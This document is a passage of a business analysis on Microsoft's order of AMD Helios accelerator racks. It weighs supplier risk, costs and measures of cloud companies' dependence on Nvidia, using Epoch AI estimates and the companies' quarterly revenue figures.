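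Nvidia has done the most to secure its supplies. Its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing. The new total is nearly six times AMD's annualized revenue, based on AMD's fourth-quarter forecast. The commitments cover several years and many components, so they do not show what share of TSMC's or the memory makers' output Nvidia has reserved. But they give its suppliers a strong reason to build factories, and leave AMD and Microsoft competing for the supply Nvidia has not already bought.

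### Which risks the AMD deal reduces

A second supplier is most useful against risks specific to one company. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over personal conduct that Nvidia's board considered inconsistent with its code of conduct. Five days later, Nvidia raised its growth forecast and said operations were continuing as usual. Kerravala concluded that Nvidia could carry out its current plans without Huang but had not yet shown who would set its long-term direction. Nvidia's next two product generations, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, are already well advanced, so any harm to its products would probably appear after 2028. By then, Microsoft's experience with Helios could make it much easier to buy more from AMD.

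| Risk to Microsoft | Effect of buying Helios |
|---|---|
| A design fault or production delay at Nvidia | Lower, in proportion to the Helios capacity installed |
| Nvidia gives priority to other customers | Lower, if Microsoft has reserved AMD supply |
| Nvidia's later products become less competitive | Lower, because Microsoft already knows AMD's hardware |
| Nvidia raises its prices | Little change during the shortage |
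| An interruption at TSMC | No change |
| A shortage of HBM | No change, or slightly worse because each rack uses more |
| Late buildings or electricity | No change |
| Faults in Helios, or a shortage of Broadcom's switches | New risk |

### The case for a single platform

Huang argued in August that customers are better off with one system for every stage of AI work. Nvidia's racks can prepare data, train a model and run it, and they work with almost any model. If demand moves from training to inference, the operator can reassign the same machines. A more specialized accelerator could lose its value if models changed. Huang was promoting his own product, but the high rents for old Hopper GPUs support this point.

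A longer useful life can outweigh a lower purchase price. If a gigawatt of hardware costs $40 billion, that is $8 billion a year over five years, or $6.7 billion a year over six, which is 17% less. AMD would have to offer a comparable discount if its racks became obsolete a year earlier. Helios may well last as long, since it can also train models. But the first racks have been running for only a few months, so nobody knows what they will be worth in 2031.

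Microsoft could also lose favourable terms by dividing its orders. Suppose Nvidia gave it 3% off for buying only Nvidia hardware, so that hardware with a list price of $100 cost $97. If Microsoft moved a fifth of the work to AMD and lost the discount, it would pay Nvidia $80 for the remainder. To save money, it would need AMD's share to cost less than $17, including the cost of switching, which is 15% below Nvidia's $20 list price for the same work. Nvidia's statement that it charges uniform prices suggests that it offers no such discount, but a large order may bring longer payment terms or more help from its engineers.

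A second platform also needs its own engineers. If Microsoft needed 500 of them, at $500,000 each a year, to keep its software running well on AMD's accelerators, they would cost $250 million a year. If AMD's hardware were 10% cheaper for the same output before counting the engineers, Microsoft would have to buy about $2.5 billion of it a year to break even. Morgan guesses that the Helios order is worth $5 billion to $10 billion, and the savings on an order that size would pay for the team for two to four years. If the order is much smaller, Microsoft is paying mainly for protection against delays and a stronger position in later negotiations.

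## How dependent the large cloud companies are on Nvidia

Microsoft can buy from AMD without buying less from Nvidia, so the Helios order alone does not show that Microsoft has become less dependent on Nvidia. The level of dependence can also differ between computing power and spending. Google gets most of its computing power from its own chips, but in 2025 it probably spent more on Nvidia's.

### Four measures of dependence

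| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | Nvidia's part of what a company spends on accelerators in a year | Machines bought earlier or leased |
| Share of installed computing power | Nvidia's part of the total speed of the accelerators a company owns | Memory, software and leased machines |
| Share of work that could run elsewhere | The part of a company's computing that already works on other chips | Whether enough of those chips are available |
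| Time to switch | How long the company would need to move a given amount of work | What the move would cost |

Nvidia's share of spending can fall while its sales rise. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on accelerators in one year, $80 billion of it with Nvidia. The next year it spends $200 billion, and Nvidia's share falls to 60%. Nvidia now receives $120 billion, half as much again as before. In general:

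new Nvidia sales / old Nvidia sales = (new spending / old spending) × (new share / old share)

If Nvidia's share fell from 80% to 60%, its sales would still grow as long as total spending rose by more than a third. The market has been growing much faster. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, Nvidia's share of new computing power could drop from 80% to 32% in a year, and it would still sell as much computing power as before.

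Nvidia's share of a company's installed computing power changes more slowly than its share of new purchases. If a company owns 100 units of computing power, 80 of them from Nvidia, and adds 150 units, 60% of them from Nvidia, Nvidia's installed share falls to 68%. If the company adds only 20 units, again 60% from Nvidia, the share falls to about 77%. Fast growth therefore makes it easier to change the make-up of a fleet, even though the amount of Nvidia hardware keeps rising.

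No cloud company publishes the share of its work that could run on chips other than Nvidia's. That share depends on both software and spare capacity. If 60% of a company's work ran equally well on AMD's chips, but those chips made up only 10% of its fleet, the company could run at most 10% of its work on them until more arrived.

In a public test in August, SemiAnalysis ran its recordings of coding agents on more than 1,000 chips, including three generations of AMD accelerators and several of Nvidia's, and praised the performance of both companies. Popular open models can therefore do this kind of work on either supplier's hardware, although the test did not yet include the MI455X. Other users have moved away from Nvidia less. OpenAI still predominantly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, which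 counts the chips that researchers use in their papers, concluded that Nvidia's challengers were moving but "still not displacing it".

Nvidia may also gain more influence over this software. According to secwatch.observer, it has agreed to buy Hugging Face. The purchase would give it control of the tests that Hugging Face runs on Azure's AMD machines. Nvidia has a commercial reason to give those tests lower priority, though doing so would risk driving away developers who want open tools.

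How quickly a cloud company can switch from Nvidia depends on the slowest step. Microsoft might need only days or months to adapt a model, but AMD has already assigned its 2027 accelerators to particular data centres, and Microsoft's main Nvidia leases run until 2031 or later. Developing an in-house chip takes longer. Microsoft will have needed more than three years to get from its first Maia chip to a large deployment. A cloud company could therefore redirect part of its new orders within a year or two, but would need at least five years to replace everything it has already bought or leased.

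### Nvidia's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips were about half of that total but provided more than 66% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Google came second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google's TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, or about a fifth of the world's total. That leaves at most about 14% for Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei together.

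Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed in dense eight-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The number of chips is harder to establish, because most companies do not publish it. Epoch AI uses a different method for each designer:

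- For Nvidia and AMD, it starts with reported revenue, divides it among chip models using executives' comments, and then divides by estimated prices. Revenue of $10 billion from a chip that sells for $25,000 would mean 400,000 chips.
- For Google, it estimates how much the company pays Broadcom, which helps design the TPU and arranges its production. It divides this by an estimated price, made up of the production cost and Broadcom's profit.
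- For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's own figure for one generation, Trainium2, together with evidence from large data centres and analysts' estimates.

Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Those errors are small for an estimate based on revenue and press reports. Epoch AI is less confident in its other figures, and least confident in those for Trainium. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span roughly a factor of two. For the TPU, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 16% to 22% of the total.

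Epoch AI compares chips by peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to inference because memory often limits performance there. By this method an MI455X counts as almost ten H100s, but it reads its memory only about seven times as fast as one H100. Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training. It also leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. Its ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, before Helios, Vera Rubin and Maia 200 arrived.

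Nvidia's share of the accelerator market is larger in money than in computing power because Nvidia sells to outside customers at a large profit margin, while Google pays Broadcom much less per unit of computing power. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, and most of those GPUs are Nvidia's. Nvidia's market share is about a half, two thirds or three quarters, depending on the measure.

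### How Microsoft compares with the other four

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table's shares of Nvidia's revenue are Epoch AI estimates. Its computing power figures are in H100-equivalents and come from Epoch AI's data, partly as reported by longform.social.

| Company | In-house accelerators | Main outside suppliers | Computing power, end of 2025 | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 | Published orders and plans |
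|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Maia | Nvidia, AMD | Just under 3.5 million | 21% | Several gigawatts of Maia from 2027; Helios volume not disclosed |
| Google | TPU | Nvidia | About 5 million | About 9% | 400,000 Nvidia GB200s (press report, 2024) |
| Amazon | Trainium | Nvidia | About 2.5 million | About 9% | At least $10 billion of Nvidia Blackwell racks (press report, January 2025) |
| Meta | MTIA | Nvidia, AMD | About 2.25 million | About 13% | 6 gigawatts from AMD, the first of them binding |
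| Oracle | None | Nvidia, AMD | Just over 1 million | 7–8% | Initially 50,000 AMD accelerators |

Microsoft has been Nvidia's largest customer. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta, the next largest American buyer. Epoch AI's main estimate is that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and a separate calculation from Microsoft's capital expenditure puts the share at 18%. That revenue was about $200 billion, so Microsoft probably spent between $36 billion and $42 billion.

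Microsoft probably depends on Nvidia more than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to its owner rather than its user, so it does not count the Nvidia GPUs that Microsoft leases from Nscale or Nebius as Microsoft's. Epoch AI also assumes that Microsoft's share of AMD's sales in 2025 was similar to its share in 2024. If Microsoft skipped the two AMD generations after the MI300X, as Shan and colleagues report, it owned fewer AMD chips than that assumption implies.

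#### Google

Google has reduced its dependence the most, with TPUs providing almost 80% of its computing power. But Google still accounts for 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or about $18 billion, compared with the $12 billion to $13 billion it spent on TPU chips in 2025. By these estimates, Nvidia received about 60% of what Google spent on the two, although Nvidia GPUs made up about a fifth of Google's computing power.

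Part of the gap arises because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips, while Google's payments to Broadcom exclude the cost of Google's own engineers and the servers around each TPU. Nvidia's profit margin, which Google does not pay on its own chips, explains much of the rest.

Google still buys Nvidia GPUs partly because its cloud customers want them. Epoch AI thinks Google and Amazon are unlikely to cut their Nvidia purchases sharply, because each would risk losing cloud customers to a competitor. It also cites an industry analyst who claimed that Google had to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs. If both explanations are right, a successful in-house chip reduces a cloud company's need for Nvidia in its own services but not in the machines it rents out.

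#### Amazon

Amazon started work on AI chips about three years after Google, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy*. Amazon announced a $4 billion investment in Anthropic in 2023, and an Amazon executive wrote privately that Anthropic had won the deal by agreeing to build its AI on Amazon's chips. Amazon then adapted its Trainium2 chip with Anthropic's help. Each Trainium2 is less powerful than Nvidia's or Google's chips, so Amazon installs twice as many in a data centre.

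Amazon thus found a large outside customer willing to do the software work, which Microsoft still lacks for Maia. Even so, Nvidia supplied most of the computing power Amazon had acquired by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That conclusion is less certain than the one about Google because the Trainium estimates are the weakest in the data.

#### Meta and Oracle

Meta is the only one of the five without a major cloud business. It writes most of the software that runs on its accelerators and has few outside customers whose programs require CUDA, so it can probably move a larger share of its work off Nvidia than Microsoft. It has also signed one of AMD's two largest contracts. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from about 11% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, so Meta had not yet reduced its Nvidia purchases.

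Oracle has the fewest alternatives to Nvidia. It has no accelerator of its own, and its largest cloud customer, OpenAI, mostly uses Nvidia chips. But its AMD order is large for a company of its size. By Epoch AI's method, 50,000 MI455X accelerators would amount to about 490,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Oracle has also kept buying from Nvidia, so AMD's share of its fleet will be smaller than this comparison suggests.

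Measured by installed computing power, Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia is much closer to Meta's and Oracle's than to Google's. Its Maia plan could change that from 2027. Helios could do the same only if the order, whose size is undisclosed, is very large.

### Nvidia's revenue compared with AMD's

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. AMD, whose quarters end about a month before Nvidia's, reported $8.5 billion for the quarter to 26 September, up 97%. The earlier figures come from Harris and NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026), and those marked "about" are calculated from the companies' reported growth rates.

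| Nvidia's quarter | Nvidia, data centre | AMD, data centre | AMD's revenue as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| To October 2025 | About $51.2 billion | About $4.3 billion | 8.5% |
| To April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 7.7% |
| To July 2026 | $89.0 billion | About $6.7 billion | 7.6% |
| To October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion | 7.9% |

AMD nearly doubled its sales in a year, but Nvidia's grew slightly faster. Nvidia's revenue rose by $18.6 billion from one quarter to the next, more than twice AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue.

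AMD is further behind in accelerators than the table shows, because its figure includes server processors. Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, notes that AMD credited both its EPYC processors and its new accelerators for the growth. Accelerators made up less than half of AMD's figure, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's figure includes networking and some CPUs, but its computing products have brought in 80 to 85% of its data-centre revenue in recent years. If that share has held, AMD's accelerator sales were at most 5% of Nvidia's.

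AMD's processors can also sell well when a customer chooses someone else's accelerator. According to Kovar, OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC processors to run the servers for its first custom chips. Lisa Su told analysts that AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled. If server sales grew by more than 100% and the whole segment by 97%, the rest of the segment, which is mostly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%. AMD's accelerator business was therefore growing more slowly than Nvidia's data-centre business up to September 2026, though that period includes only the first Helios shipments.

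#### AMD's outlook for 2027

AMD expects much faster growth in 2027, with server revenue doubling and AI revenue growing faster than it had projected three months earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, visited Taiwan in October to meet suppliers and said afterwards that AMD would have substantially more to sell. Customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD accelerators in 2027.

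Three gigawatts would be worth $60 billion to $90 billion at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, a range that fits AMD's forecast for its Meta contract. Nvidia's growth forecast implies data-centre revenue of roughly $680 billion over about the same period. AMD would then have 8 to 12% of the two companies' combined accelerator revenue, up from 4% or less now.

AMD could thus double or triple its share in a year while Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by more than half from its current rate. Some of the 3 gigawatts may be delayed until 2028, and AMD may charge less per gigawatt than this range assumes. But even if customers install all of it on time, they would be buying far more from Nvidia than they do today.

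### Two readings of the Azure deal

Microsoft may have chosen Helios because large buyers are moving away from Nvidia, or because demand exceeds supply and buyers are adding every supplier they can find. The results that Nvidia and its competitors report should differ depending on which explanation is right.

| Evidence | Expected if buyers are moving away | Expected if buyers are adding every supplier | Data so far |
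|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers | They fall, or lag well behind the hyperscalers' spending | They grow roughly in line with spending | Up about 71% in a year |
| AMD's sales compared with Nvidia's | They rise | They can stay level | 8.5% a year ago, 7.9% now |
| Nvidia's prices | They fall | They hold or rise | Increases planned for early 2027 |
| Hyperscalers with good chips of their own | They buy little from Nvidia | They keep buying | Google and Amazon each provided about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 |
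| Work already running on Nvidia GPUs | It moves to other chips | It stays, and other chips take new work | Not published |

Nvidia's hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the latest quarter, according to a breakdown in secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's results. Its other data-centre customers bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. Working backwards, the hyperscalers must have spent about $35 billion a year earlier and the other customers about $16 billion.

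Hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia rose by about 71%, even though their share of its data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%. Their total capital expenditure is growing at a similar rate. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion in 2025 and expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, an increase of at least 75%. These totals include buildings, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that Nvidia is receiving a much smaller part of their budgets.

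Hyperscalers also indirectly account for some of the growth in Nvidia's sales to other customers. Nvidia counts AI cloud companies among those customers, and several of them buy GPUs to lease to Microsoft. When Nscale buys a rack for Microsoft, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's direct sales falls even though Microsoft becomes more dependent on Nvidia.

Other reports from the summer also support the idea that buyers are adding suppliers. In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Charlene Chen, 2026) said that Nvidia was extending its dominance from training into inference, the work Microsoft bought Helios for. In August, *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* (Morgan, 2026) suggested that AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems even as its own sales soared. Both articles appeared before the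 first Helios racks were running, so they describe AMD's position with its older accelerators.

But Nvidia's sales are a poor measure of what its customers would prefer. During the shortage, other customers would buy any GPUs that Microsoft turned down, so Nvidia's revenue would be the same. Market share therefore mostly reflects which chip designer secured the most memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, by value. However good Helios is, AMD cannot gain share quickly without more memory and packaging.

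The data do not rule out that buyers want to leave Nvidia. Microsoft may want to depend less on Nvidia but be unable to do so yet. Its October goal of making Maia the main inference system for its own products is better evidence that it wants to than the Helios order is.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 are slightly more favourable to AMD. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, 12% more than in the previous quarter, but only about 4% more per week because the forecast quarter is a week longer. AMD expects its total revenue to rise by about 27%. The gap could easily be temporary, because it covers a single quarter in which AMD is introducing a new product and expensive memory is holding Nvidia back. A gap of that size throughout 2027 would be stronger evidence of a change in market share.

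Data up to November 2026 are more consistent with a shortage of AI accelerators than with the large cloud companies moving away from Nvidia. The Azure deal is consistent with either explanation, because neither Microsoft nor AMD disclosed how many racks Microsoft ordered or whether those racks will replace Nvidia hardware.

### Whether a second source matters if Nvidia keeps its lead

A second supplier can be useful to Microsoft even if it never takes much of Nvidia's business. Dominic Daninger, an engineering executive at the system builder Nor-Tech, told Harris about the Azure deal, "Competition always breeds innovation." His company sells both AMD and Nvidia products, so he benefits from having a choice.

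The main benefit of buying some Helios racks is that Microsoft could switch to AMD faster. Its engineers have to solve many of the same problems for ten racks as for a thousand, such as how to install and cool them, how to spread a model over 72 accelerators, and how to find faults. If Nvidia ran into serious trouble in 2029 and Microsoft wanted to move a fifth of its purchases to AMD, that would be about $6.8 billion a quarter, based on its current spending of about $34 billion a quarter on short-lived assets. If experience with Helios let Microsoft start six months sooner, it could use about $13.6 billion of equipment that it would otherwise have had to wait for. It would get this benefit even if AMD had supplied only a few percent of its accelerators until then.

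Nvidia also depends on the large cloud companies, which provide more than half of its data-centre revenue. Microsoft alone provided about a fifth in 2025, and Nvidia would find it hard to replace a customer of that size once the shortage ends. Microsoft can use this as leverage only if it has another supplier, and a working Helios deployment makes a threat to switch more credible than AMD's specifications do.

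If Nvidia fell short, every large buyer would turn to AMD at the same time, which weakens the argument. A 20% shortfall from the roughly 17 gigawatts that Nvidia's forecast implies for 2027 would remove 3.4 gigawatts, more than all the AMD capacity that customers plan to install that year. Google and Amazon could fill part of the gap with their own chips. Google has already begun to make its chips, called TPUs, available to others, since Broadcom planned to sell them to customers such as Anthropic in 2026.

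The benefit also fades if Microsoft stops buying. After skipping two AMD generations, it still has some of its earlier software and experience, but it has to learn to operate a new kind of machine. To keep AMD as a usable alternative, Microsoft will probably have to buy at least some of each new generation, even in years when Nvidia has plenty to sell.
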